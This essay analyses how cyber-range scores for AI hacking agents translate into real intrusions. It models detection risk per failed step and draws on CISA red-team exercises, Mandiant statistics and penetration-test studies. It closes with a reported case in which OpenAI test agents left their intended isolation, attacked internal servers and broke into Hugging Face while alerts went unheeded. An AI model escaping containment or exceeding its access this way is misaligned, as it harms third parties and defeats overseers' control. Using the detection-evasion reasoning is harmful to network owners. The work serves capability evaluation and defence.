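The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful run contained 40 failed actions. If each failure has a 2% chance of ending the operation, the intruder has a 45% chance of surviving all 40, and the 60% range score falls to about 27%. At 5% per failure, the survival chance is 13% and the score falls to about 8%. A 1.7% risk per failure would halve the score, while a 0.5% risk would lower it only to 49%.

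Only failures that could affect the target or alert a defender belong in this count. If an agent makes a typo in a script on its own machine, nobody at the victim company will notice. A ten-minute lockout doesn't count as termination unless it leads someone to discover the intruder.

The estimate is for an intruder who needs one particular victim; an intruder who can move on to another loses less. It also relies on three assumptions, none of them exactly true: that failures are independent, that $h$ stays constant, and that the agent behaves as it did in the range.

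### How the assumptions change the estimate

An agent's failures are probably not independent, because there are some steps it can't complete however often it tries. Free retries then help less than the formula suggests. Suppose the 30% success chance is an average over two equally common kinds of step, one that the agent completes on 60% of attempts and one that it can never complete. With ten attempts, it would succeed 50% of the time in a range and 44% of the time with $h=0.2$, a loss of 6 percentage points instead of 29.

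Evidence from other tasks suggests that failures do cluster in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's repeated tests of AI agents on the same tasks. In 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These were separate runs, not attempts within a run, so they don't provide a correction for the formula, but they do suggest that assuming independence overstates the loss from a termination risk.

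The assumption of a constant $h$ resembles a simple model of ordinary task failure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord called the evidence merely suggestive, and Zhao quotes him as later concluding that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

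Zhao shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't settle whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail on the hard ones early, and those still going are mostly working on easy ones. The average failure rate then falls even if the rate for each task is constant. Similarly, intruders who are still inside after 30 failures may mostly be in networks that nobody watches, even if the risk of being caught in any given network has not changed. An evaluator would need repeated operations against the same network to tell whether the risk there falls or only the average does.

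Differences in termination risk between networks can greatly change an intruder's average chance of success. Suppose half of all networks are unwatched and have no termination risk, while the other half are watched and have a 10% risk per failure. The 60% range score then falls to about 30% on average, compared with 8% if every network had the average risk of 5%. But an intruder who needs one particular victim has a 60% chance if that network is unwatched and about a 1% chance if it is watched.

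Uneven risk within a single operation has the opposite effect. If 38 of the 40 failures are harmless and the other two each have a 50% chance of ending the operation, the average risk is 2.5% per failure. The intruder survives 25% of the time, compared with 36% if every failure carried a 2.5% risk. The risk may also grow during an operation, because an analyst who ignored one alert may investigate after the fifth. A value of $h$ measured only on early failures would then be too low for the rest of the operation.

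The third assumption, that behaviour stays unchanged, probably makes the estimated loss too large. An agent that knows some failures are irreversible could check more before it acts. If it cut its failures from 40 to 10 without becoming worse at the task, its chance of success at $h=0.05$ would be 36% instead of 8%. But extra checks would use tokens, and a very cautious agent might never finish.

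The formulas also leave out actions that succeed. An intruder can log in with a stolen password on the first attempt and still set off an alert, or lose access while copying out data without making a technical mistake. Counting only failures therefore understates the loss. Lasting changes to a network can also help an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues saw an AI model save time and money by building on changes another model had already made to the target. An earlier intruder's changes may also remain in a real network.

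### Site reliability as an early sign

Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering for signs that AI agents are learning to work in live networks. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep large online services running. Like intruders, they can't search for a solution by trying everything, because an action such as deleting the main database would end the search permanently. Heelan thinks that if companies successfully sell SRE agents built on general-purpose models, the same models can probably do many of the hacking tasks that require work inside a live network. In January, he knew of no company that had fully automated SRE work.

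Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, gave a similar answer in a March talk titled *Can Claude Fix Itself?* He said Claude could not yet replace on-call engineers, although many people would not be surprised if a later model could. He found that Claude searched logs far faster than a person but was unreliable at explaining what had gone wrong. When a cache failure forced the service to process many requests again, Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers.

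Since then, companies have given agents more of this work. Cognition's *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that its agent handled half of one customer's incidents from start to finish. The agent runs on general-purpose models from several developers, as Heelan's test requires. With GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, it fixed all 17 faults in a benchmark called SREGym-Lite. The best published result for Claude Sonnet 5, with different software around the model, was 45%. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the benchmark is itself a contained test. The customer's incidents are more relevant, but the announcement doesn't describe their difficulty.

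Operators also restrict their agents to prevent irreversible mistakes. Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a Google agent that fixes minor incidents alone but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Google requires the systems its agents use to offer a "dry run", which predicts an action's effects without carrying it out. Engineers can also pause all the agents at once.

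Unlike a site reliability engineering (SRE) agent, an intruder gets no documentation, approval for risky commands or dry runs from the system's engineers. Even reading can be dangerous for an intruder's agent, because searching thousands of files, which is normal work for an SRE agent, may set off an alert. Progress in SRE work is good evidence that agents are getting better at choosing sensible actions in live systems, which would mean fewer failures. It is much weaker evidence of how often one of the remaining failures would get an intruder thrown out.

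## The case that ranges overstate little, or understate

Many intruders do not need a particular victim. If they are thrown out of one network, they can often attack another, so an irreversible failure sets them back much less than it would an intruder with only one target. Ranges also limit agents in ways that real networks do not, for example by ending a run when the agent uses up its tokens.

### Many possible victims

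In the earlier example, a 5% termination risk on each of 40 failed actions reduced an agent's 60% range score to about an 8% chance against a real network. Those are poor odds against any one company. But if the agent attacks 30 companies and its chances against each are independent, it gets through at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.08)^{30}=1-0.92^{30}\approx 0.92.$$

Even with only nine targets, an AI attacker has a better-than-even chance of at least one success. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 30 attempts would cost about $2,550.

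The chance of at least one success makes the range look more accurate than it is, though. Thirty attacks would produce 18 victims on average at a 60% success rate but only 2.4 at 8%, so the range still overstates the number of victims by a factor of 7.5. The attacker could make up the difference by attacking 225 companies instead of 30, which takes more money and time but no more skill.

The calculation also depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that security companies already recognise the attacker's tool and block it everywhere, and that otherwise it works on 16% of targets. The average is still 8% per target, but the chance of at least one success in 30 falls from 92% to about 50%. The BlueKeep attackers ran a risk of this kind, since crashes on a few honeypots exposed the method and servers they were using against all their targets.

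*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attackers looked for management pages that were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. The firewalls' settings contained more passwords, which the attackers used to enter the networks behind them. At several organisations, they took the complete database of login credentials.

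The attackers used at least two commercial AI models to plan their attacks, write their tools and suggest what to do next inside a victim's network. AWS rates the attackers' own skill as low to medium and says they could not fix an exploit that failed. Their notes record many failures, because targets had installed patches, closed the ports the attack needed or ran a version of the operating system it did not work on. For one victim, they concluded the key systems were "well-protected". When they met strong defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets".

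The campaign is good evidence that some attackers treat victims as interchangeable and can do a lot of damage despite failing often. It is much weaker evidence about termination risk. AWS does not say how many devices the attackers tried, so their success rate per target is unknown. Most of the failures in the attackers' notes happened because the target had no suitable weakness, not because a mistake got them thrown out. People ran this campaign with AI assistance, so it does not show how an autonomous agent would have coped.

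The attackers did make one mistake that affected the whole campaign. They left their attack plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Amazon's investigators found the files and shared what they learned with other organisations, which AWS says made the attackers less effective.

### Rehearsal on a copy

Attackers who need one particular victim cannot switch to another when they fail, but they can choose where to make many of their mistakes. For example, guessing passwords at a company's login page risks locking the account. An intruder who has stolen a hash (a scrambled form of the password that a computer can check guesses against) can instead make millions of guesses on their own machine without the company noticing.

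Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, built this difference into a test of an AI agent attacking Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of Windows servers with many deliberate weaknesses. They let the agent guess passwords offline but told it not to try long lists of passwords against the network, because real attackers avoid doing so.

Many of an agent's failures can be harmless. In their logs, an average of 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. One offline password-cracking program failed in 32 of 34 calls, mostly because the agent gave it hashes in the wrong format. Such a failure would not alert anyone at a real company, so an evaluator who counted every failed command as a risk would overestimate the danger to the intruder. However, the agent used OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

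Rehearsing a whole attack requires a copy of the target. The best-known reported case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Reuters' *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes* summarises a January 2011 New York Times report that Israel had tested the worm over the previous two years at its Dimona nuclear complex, on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Deccan Herald quotes an American expert on nuclear intelligence from the same report: "The reason the worm has been effective is that the Israelis tried it out." Both accounts rely on the Times and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other.

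If the report is right, the developers could wreck centrifuges at Dimona without raising suspicion at Natanz. Schneier, in *More Stuxnet News*, notes that the worm also secretly recorded normal operations at Natanz and played the readings back to the operators while the centrifuges spun out of control. The developers could test the recording and playback on a replica, but the readings had to come from the real plant.

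Few attackers can build a replica of a nuclear plant, but a practice copy of an office network takes little time or equipment. In their replication report, Happe and Cito (2026) say that the practice network GOAD takes two to three hours to install, and they ran it on a single desktop computer. An attacker could use such a network to practise common techniques and find out which of their tools are unreliable. They would not learn the victim's passwords or which monitoring software the victim uses. Happe and Cito point out that one guessed password may let the agent in, while the same password with an exclamation mark added may run into a strict lockout policy. An attacker cannot learn which of the two is right from a copy with different passwords.

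Practicing on a copy does not remove bad luck either. Some exploits work only some of the time, even on a vulnerable machine, and may crash it when they fail. The attacker can learn from practice how often this happens and may choose another method. If they still use the exploit, it can crash the real target on the first attempt.

An agent on a range usually has to develop its attacks against the target itself, so some of its failures are ones a real attacker would have made in private, on a copy of the target. It makes sense not to penalise those. How much this matters depends on how many failures the attacker can move to the copy. If rehearsal removed half of the 40 failures in the earlier example, the chance of success against one network would rise from 8% to about 22%. If it removed 36 of them, the chance would be 49%, fairly close to the range score of 60%.

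### What an intruder keeps from the last attempt

An agent starts each new run on a range with no information from earlier runs, and the network has no trace of them. A real intruder who returns to a network still has their notes and any passwords they stole, and some of their changes may still be in place. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* notes that no attacker in existing ranges persists beyond the session.

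RAND researchers saw this kind of advantage by accident while studying how accessible hacking has become. They had already run an experiment, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which human participants with different levels of skill attempted three complete attack chains. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours, but almost none completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in success between the two groups were generally not statistically significant.

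Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

During these tests, one model built on another's earlier progress against the same target, which Sperisen and colleagues call a piggy-back attack. They warn that AI agents may be able to exploit a company's systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest if the company only partly repairs them after an intrusion.

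This is a single observation, and the target was a passive system that nobody had cleaned up. But the potential advantage is easy to see on a long range. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones in April. An intruder who got that far into a real network and could later resume from the same point would have ten steps left, whereas the next run on the range begins at step 1.

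Defenders can also learn from the last attempt, and may have read the logs, changed the stolen passwords or closed the way in. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders got back in even though the plant had changed its passwords. A returning intruder is better off than an agent on a fresh range only if the victim has missed enough of what the first attempt left behind.

### When a broken range stays broken

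Happe and Cito note that an exploit that crashes its target can close off attacks the intruder would have made later through the same machine. On a real network, an administrator may soon restart the machine. In a conventional range, according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the state of the network changes only in response to the participant's actions, so a machine that does not restart by itself stays down.

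Real organisations have good reason to get their machines running again. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) simulated this pressure in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, which tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. A defender could shut down or isolate a machine to keep the attacker out, but it was penalised for the disruption. An administrator under the same pressure may restart a crashed server before finding out why it crashed, and the intruder can then try again.

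An exploit might work on 40% of attempts, crash the service on 30% and fail harmlessly on the other 30%. In a range where a crashed service stays down, the agent eventually gets in with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.3)$, or about 57%. On a real network, if an administrator restarts the service after every crash without investigating, the agent is almost certain to get in after enough attempts. If the administrator finds and closes the way in after half of the crashes and only restarts the service after the rest, the agent's chance is $0.4/(0.4+0.15)$, or about 73%. In both cases, the range is harsher than the real network for this step.

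Evaluators report that agents damage their test networks. Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding theirs, GOAD, after every run because of the agent's "invasive and destructive actions". How much the damage lowers a score depends on what the evaluators count. Happe and Cito counted the user accounts that the agent compromised in two hours. An agent that crashed a server would keep credit for the accounts it already had, but could not gain any more through that server.

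*APT-Agent* (2026) counted a run as a success only if its agent stole a file from a deliberately vulnerable machine within 30 iterations per stage. An agent that found the right flaw but permanently crashed the service would get the same result as one that never found the flaw. The success rate therefore cannot show how many runs failed because the agent broke the target.

Adding an administrator to a range would not necessarily make it easier for the attacker, because someone who repairs machines may also notice the intruder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, and in one scenario the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to none. But these defenders secured and watched the network throughout the attack, which is more attention than most real servers get. Employees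 of the company that supplied some of the ranges also co-wrote the paper.

One defender, which ran on a smaller model, locked itself out and did not replace stolen passwords. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had without a defender. Having a defender is therefore not enough to make a real network harder to attack than a range.

A crash may also be what the attacker wants. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the objective on The Last Ones is to steal data from a protected database. An agent that crashed the database would fail, but a saboteur who did the same might have succeeded. Extortionists also benefit from disruption, because victims who cannot work are more likely to pay. The FortiGate attackers targeted backup servers, and AWS notes that controlling these lets an attacker destroy a victim's ability to recover before deploying ransomware, which makes files unusable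 until the victim pays.

Even these attackers usually need the crash to happen at the right time. If an extortionist crashes a server before reaching the backups, the victim may investigate and cut off the attacker's access. Stuxnet showed operators false readings, presumably because its developers wanted the damage to go unnoticed. A range will understate what a saboteur can do if it counts every crash as a failure, and overstate it if it counts every crash as a success.

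### Budgets and human help

Range scores also depend on how long evaluators let the agent work, and a determined attacker could keep going past that limit. AISI stops a run at 100 million tokens, when several models' scores are still rising. Liu and colleagues gave their agents a budget of 500 rounds for an attack inside a network and told them to use as much of it as possible.

Happe and Cito stopped each run after two hours, when their agent had an average of 6.5 leads that it had noted but not followed up, such as a server with a known weakness. They ended the experiment after six runs because further runs were producing no new leads or compromised accounts. This suggests that the agent would have gained more from longer runs than from additional ones, although some of the leads might have failed.

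*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which used a live network, also gave participants little time. They had up to 10 hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. But the IT team knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would otherwise have blocked. The time limit probably lowered the results and the approvals probably raised them, so the net effect is unclear.

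A larger budget helps most with work that does not touch the victim's network, such as studying stolen code or planning the next step. Extra attempts against the live network are less useful because each failure can end the operation. So some of the further improvement suggested by rising curves on a range may not appear on a network where failures have consequences.

AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in one of its own systems, and one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. The attack combined five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. This supports the view that the skills measured on ranges carry over to real systems, but it does not show whether an intruder could use the attack without getting caught.

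Range agents also usually work alone, while a real attacker can watch an agent and help when it gets stuck. TechInformed reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 listed failures such as losing track of an operation's state and not recovering from simple errors without human intervention. A person who corrected such errors could turn some failed runs into successes. Help probably adds less now than it did then, because AISI has seen a newer version of Mythos Preview finish The Last Ones without help in 6 of 10 attempts, but it could still matter in the other four.

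How much human help adds depends on the helper's skill. The participants in RAND's first experiment added little to the chatbots of 2025, and the FortiGate attackers could not repair their own failed exploits. A skilled operator could do more, such as notice that the agent had overlooked a password or was about to crash an important server. Range scores for unaided agents are therefore more likely to understate what experts can do with the same models than what novices can.

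### One required victim or any victim

An attacker with 30 independent targets needs a success rate of only 2.3% per target to have an even chance of getting into at least one. A range score of 60% would then overstate the success rate against any single network by a factor of about 26, yet the attacker could still expect to find a victim before long. But an intruder who needs one specific network out of the 30 would almost certainly fail.

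Many attackers fall between these extremes. A spy who wants a company's designs may also be able to get them from a supplier. The Petro Rabigh intruders later took an interest in similar refineries in the United States. An attacker with three acceptable targets and an 8% chance against each has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, if the outcomes are independent. Three routes into the same company usually give a lower chance, because a single alert may lead its security team to close all of them.

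How to interpret a range result therefore depends on which targets the reader is concerned about. A government that wants to know whether an AI system could break into some poorly defended company should take a high score seriously, even if there is a substantial risk that a failure would end a real attack. A company that wants to know whether the system could break into its own network needs to estimate what would happen there after the first few failures.

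## What real networks do after an intruder's step fails

In the earlier example, an agent with a 60% range score lost little of its chance of success at a termination risk of 0.5% per failure, but most of it at 5%. The true risk depends on how often organisations notice a failed action and respond to it. Government exercises, incident statistics and two cases of AI agents on live networks provide some evidence, although nobody collected it for this purpose.

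### The chain from a failure to a lost operation

A failed action usually ends an operation only if four things happen. Something on the network has to record the failure in a log. Monitoring software has to pick out the log entry and raise an alert. A person has to read the alert and take it seriously. Finally, the defenders have to do something that shuts the intruder out before the intruder has finished. The termination risk $h$ is the product of the four probabilities:

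$$h=P(\text{log})\times P(\text{alert}\mid\text{log})\times P(\text{attention}\mid\text{alert})\times P(\text{effective response}\mid\text{attention})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance of an alert once a log entry exists. Each event can happen only after the one before it, so the formula holds even if the same weakness, such as a staff shortage, affects several steps.

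The table applies the formula to three imaginary networks. The percentages in its first four rows are assumptions, chosen only to show how the factors combine.

| | Little monitoring | Some monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a log entry | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| The log entry raises an alert | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Someone takes the alert seriously | 20% | 50% | 90% |
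| The response shuts the intruder out | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| **Termination risk per failure ($h$)** | 0.1% | 2.7% | 26% |
| Chance of surviving 40 failures | 96% | 33% | Almost zero |

The closely monitored network is better than the first at every step, by a factor of ten at most, but these differences multiply, so its termination risk is over 250 times as high. Improving a weak step also raises $h$ more than improving a strong one. In the middle network, perfect logging would raise $h$ only from 2.7% to 3%, while taking every alert seriously would double it to 5.4%.

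Some failures can end an operation without passing through all four steps. EDR software can block a program or isolate a machine while nobody is watching. After a crash, employees may complain that a system is down, which can bring in an administrator who never saw an alert. Each of these routes adds to $h$. If automatic blocking had a separate 1% chance of ending the operation after each failure, the risk in the middle network would rise from 2.7% to about 3.7%.

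Which responses work depends on how much of the network the intruder already controls. Isolating a hacked workstation removes all of the intruder's access if it is the only machine they control, but an intruder with footholds on 20 machines loses only one and learns that defenders are looking.

### Thirteen noisy events in two organisations

CISA's red-team assessments come closest to directly measuring how real networks respond after an intruder's step fails. The agency's own hackers attack an organisation's network while only a few of the organisation's employees know about the test. The team first tries to stay hidden. In two of the published assessments, it then deliberately made its activity easier to detect to see how the organisation would react.

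CISA (2023) reported on a 2022 assessment of a large critical-infrastructure organisation whose approach to security the agency considered mature. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) covers another critical-infrastructure organisation. Each assessment lasted about three months and included 13 noisy events, which were nearly the same in both. The domain controller in the table is the server that manages logins for a Windows network.

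| Noisy event | Reaction in the 2023 report | Reaction in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of internal machines | None | Defenders did not report noticing the scan, but blocked a web domain the team was using |
| Bulk collection of data on accounts and computers | Defenders isolated the machine and sent it for forensic examination | The same block, which temporarily cost the team six servers |
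| Sending 1 GB of mock sensitive data out | None | The first attempt failed, probably because of a proxy; hours after the second succeeded, defenders cut off the machine |
| Unencrypted traffic from a workstation to an outside machine | None | Defenders blocked the outside machine and the team's domains |
| Locking several administrators' accounts | None | The accounts reopened within minutes |
| Creating local administrator accounts (two events) | None | Software removed the accounts' administrator rights |
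| Creating a domain administrator account | None | None, because someone had switched the alert off |
| Moving between machines with an administrator's account (two events) | None | None |
| Unencrypted traffic from a domain controller | None | None |
| Running a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Antivirus software removed it | Endpoint protection removed it |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

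In the first organisation, 10 of the 13 events drew no reaction, and only one reaction made the team lose a machine. The second organisation did better, but it mostly blocked the addresses the team was using and did not always find the machine behind the traffic.

The lockouts come closest to a mistake an AI agent might make. CISA could not identify any human response to them at either organisation, although locking out several administrators at once should look alarming. At the second organisation, a timer or an automatic repair probably unlocked the accounts.

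The switched-off alert shows how a single setting can keep defenders from being warned. After the team and its contacts in the organisation discovered the problem, they had the alert switched back on. The team then repeated the event, and the alert appeared. A range designer who copied this network's list of alerts without checking which ones were active would have built a stricter defender than the real one.

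None of the 26 events ended the team's operation. Four or five of them caused the team to lose some access, depending on whether the single block that followed both the scan and the data collection counts once or twice. Some of those losses could have ended the operation of an intruder with only one foothold.

The team designed these events to provoke a reaction, so they were much noisier than most failures. An ordinary failed exploit would presumably attract less attention. But the team could not see everything the second organisation did, so it may have missed some reactions. That organisation had also told its defenders earlier in the assessment to watch the team without blocking it. This may have weakened some later reactions, although the defenders did block things during the noisy events.

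### Alerts that nobody reads

The red teams also made unplanned mistakes. In the 2024 report's assessment, the team sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but an EDR product stopped them. The team had not tested its files against that product because it did not know the organisation used it, which illustrates the limits of rehearsing on a private copy.

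The EDR product also raised an alert, but CISA says the defenders neither read it nor responded to it. The team therefore lost only one way in. It kept searching and got in through a web server. A week of failed attempts against the same employee had given the defenders a good chance to learn that someone was targeting them.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the SILENTSHIELD exercise, which CISA ran against a large civilian agency of the US government in 2023. CISA's team first imitated state-backed hackers. After reaching its initial goals, it switched to a wider range of tools, including those of less skilled attackers, to get noticed. The agency's security operations centre (SOC), which is responsible for spotting attacks, did not find the team. After five months, the team announced itself.

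EDR products quarantined several of the team's tools, including the one from the first phishing email, but the defenders did not always read EDR alerts as part of their daily routine. A bug in one of the team's programs caused it to send 8 GB of continuous traffic out of the network in a single afternoon, and no monitoring tool flagged the traffic as unusual.

The agency's system administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on a group of servers, but CISA found that the SOC never heard about it. The team could see the administrators searching and moved its access elsewhere. In terms of the formula, a person had paid attention, but this did not lead to an effective response.

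How unread alerts are distributed across organisations also affects how failures add up, as the mix of watched and unwatched networks did earlier. If half of all organisations with some monitoring took every alert seriously and the other half read none, the average $h$ would stay at 2.7%, but the intruder's average chance of surviving 40 failures would rise from 33% to about 55%. The SILENTSHIELD exercise suggests that this uneven split is often more realistic than an even one, since the neglect there was part of the agency's routine and lasted for months.

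### What defenders achieve once they are looking

Defenders can undo much of an intruder's progress once they know where to start. In the assessment from the 2024 report, CISA officially notified the organisation of the flaw the red team had used to get in, because real attackers could have used it too. The defenders began to search the network and declared an incident a week after taking the vulnerable website off the internet. Over several weeks, they removed the team from machine after machine until it had footholds on only four.

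The team had to spend much of its time restoring access, and the defenders delayed it in reaching many sensitive systems, though it still reached some. The organisation then told the defenders to stand down so that the exercise could continue. They might have ended the intrusion if they had been allowed to carry on, but they knew about it and had still not ended it after several weeks of work.

An outside warning prompted this response, so the case provides little evidence of how often an intruder's own failures would prompt one. It provides better evidence about the last factor in the formula, effective response, which can be difficult even when the first three steps are certain.

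One reason is that shutting an intruder out can hurt the organisation. The defenders noticed unusual logins from a server that managed many other machines. According to CISA, responding to a real intruder would have required shutting down that server, which would have taken hundreds of systems offline. Managers may delay a shutdown like this until they are sure, which gives the intruder more time.

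The agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise responded slowly for more ordinary reasons. CISA told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server soon after the break-in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not thoroughly examine the affected servers. Some of its technical teams used different tools and did not share information. The SOC could not quickly change its detection rules because other groups controlled the software.

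These three assessments are a small sample, and all date from before AI tools were common in defence. More broadly, CISA reports that its red teams usually get into the system that controls accounts in a Windows network, and that the agency rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively.

### How long intruders stay and who finds them

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone discovers them, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got hired as remote IT workers.

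If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 14 days would mean a chance of about 5% per day, and a median of 122 days about 0.6%. At 5% per day, an intruder who spent 20 hours in a network, as a human expert might on The Last Ones, would have about a 4% chance of being discovered before finishing.

That figure does not show how likely each failure is to expose an intruder, because Mandiant does not count intruders' mistakes. Most of those intruders were probably also more careful than an agent that fails 40 times in one evening. An intruder who concentrates all their noise in a few hours might be discovered much sooner than the median suggests. But defenders would also have only those few hours to stop the attack, and discovering it the next day would be too late.

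Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%. The first figure was up from 43% in 2024, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, sees the rise as a sign that organisations are getting better at watching their own networks.

In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim organisation first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, usually through a ransom demand. These attackers had got far enough to make a demand before anyone there understood what was happening, so any mistakes they made along the way had not led to a response in time.

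Old mistakes can still expose an intruder, as at Petro Rabigh, but only while the logs exist. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on devices that can't run EDR software, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. The SILENTSHIELD agency kept some logs for 60 to 90 days and kept quarantined files for only 30. Once those records are deleted, nobody can connect a failed first step with what the intruder did later.

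### Intrusions missing from the statistics

Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and then paid Mandiant to investigate. They leave out the many intrusions that nobody ever discovers and the many that fail so early that the company has no reason to call a consultant, such as when antivirus software deletes the intruder's only tool in the first minute.

Investigators' data omit intrusions that failed early, which makes defenders look worse than they are, and intrusions that were never discovered, which makes them look better. An investigator might see 200 of 1,000 intrusions. If the victims found 52% of those themselves, as in the Mandiant data, that is 104. If defences stopped another 600 within hours and 200 stayed hidden for good, defenders caught 704 of the 1,000. If defences stopped only 100 early and 700 stayed hidden, defenders caught 204. The investigator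 would publish the same 52% in both cases.

Dwell-time data has the same problem. It omits intruders nobody has found yet and may omit those that software blocked after ten seconds. A longer median can even be a good sign if investigators have started to find old intrusions they used to miss.

Red-team assessments avoid this selection problem because the team knows everything it did, including what nobody noticed, but they have another. The two critical-infrastructure organisations had asked CISA to test them, and CISA, which publishes assessments to teach lessons, may prefer cases in which something went wrong. It is therefore hard to tell whether such organisations are better or worse than average at catching intruders.

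### AI agents on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested how well ten professionals and several AI agents could find weaknesses in a university's computer-science network of about 8,000 machines while people were using it for their work. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall. In its better configuration, it reported 11 weaknesses, nine of which were real.

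The university requires EDR software, intrusion detection and central logging on all systems it considers moderate or high risk, so the first steps of the chain were in place, at least on the more important machines.

The IT staff approved flagged actions instead of blocking them, so the results can't show how often a mistake would have got an agent removed from the network. They do show that some actions raised alerts, and that a person looked at them and would have intervened.

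A count of those approvals would be more useful for estimating $h$ than the agents' final scores. For example, if 500 actions failed and the staff would otherwise have blocked 5 of them, the risk of an intervention would have been about 1% per failure. Researchers could collect this count in future tests without letting anyone block an action. They would also need to ask whether each block would have ended the attack or only delayed it.

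The approvals may have helped the agents more than the professionals. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and software that counts suspicious events within a period is more likely to raise an alert when many arrive together. If the agents did trigger more alerts, an ordinary IT department would have reduced their lead over the professionals.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out and looked for material that would help them with the test. Nobody had warned Hugging Face or asked its staff to hold back, so this is a rare case of AI agents facing defenders who were not taking part in an experiment. OpenAI's staff were also defenders, since the agents attacked its research systems first.

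OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning machines in OpenAI's research environment. Responders investigated and correctly traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents lost nothing, even though their activity had been logged, had raised an alert and had been investigated.

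An outage got a stronger reaction. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal server that supplied software packages. Monitoring raised an alert the next day. Responders found that the agents had taken over the server, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Similarly, at Petro Rabigh, people looked for an explanation only after the plant had shut down.

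The response did not last. The managers responsible had not understood that the agents were using the server to exchange messages, or why that mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A crash had cut off their access, as it would in a range with lasting consequences, but only for about three days.

Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, so it must have noticed within five days of the first break-in. That is well below the 14-day median that Mandiant reports, but the agents already had the data by then.

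OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, three days after that disclosure. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had responded first, even though OpenAI was running the agents and had more information about them.

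Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Another company might not have ignored the same alerts. OpenAI's responders knew that the scan came from their own test, so they had a harmless explanation that they would not have had for a stranger's scan.

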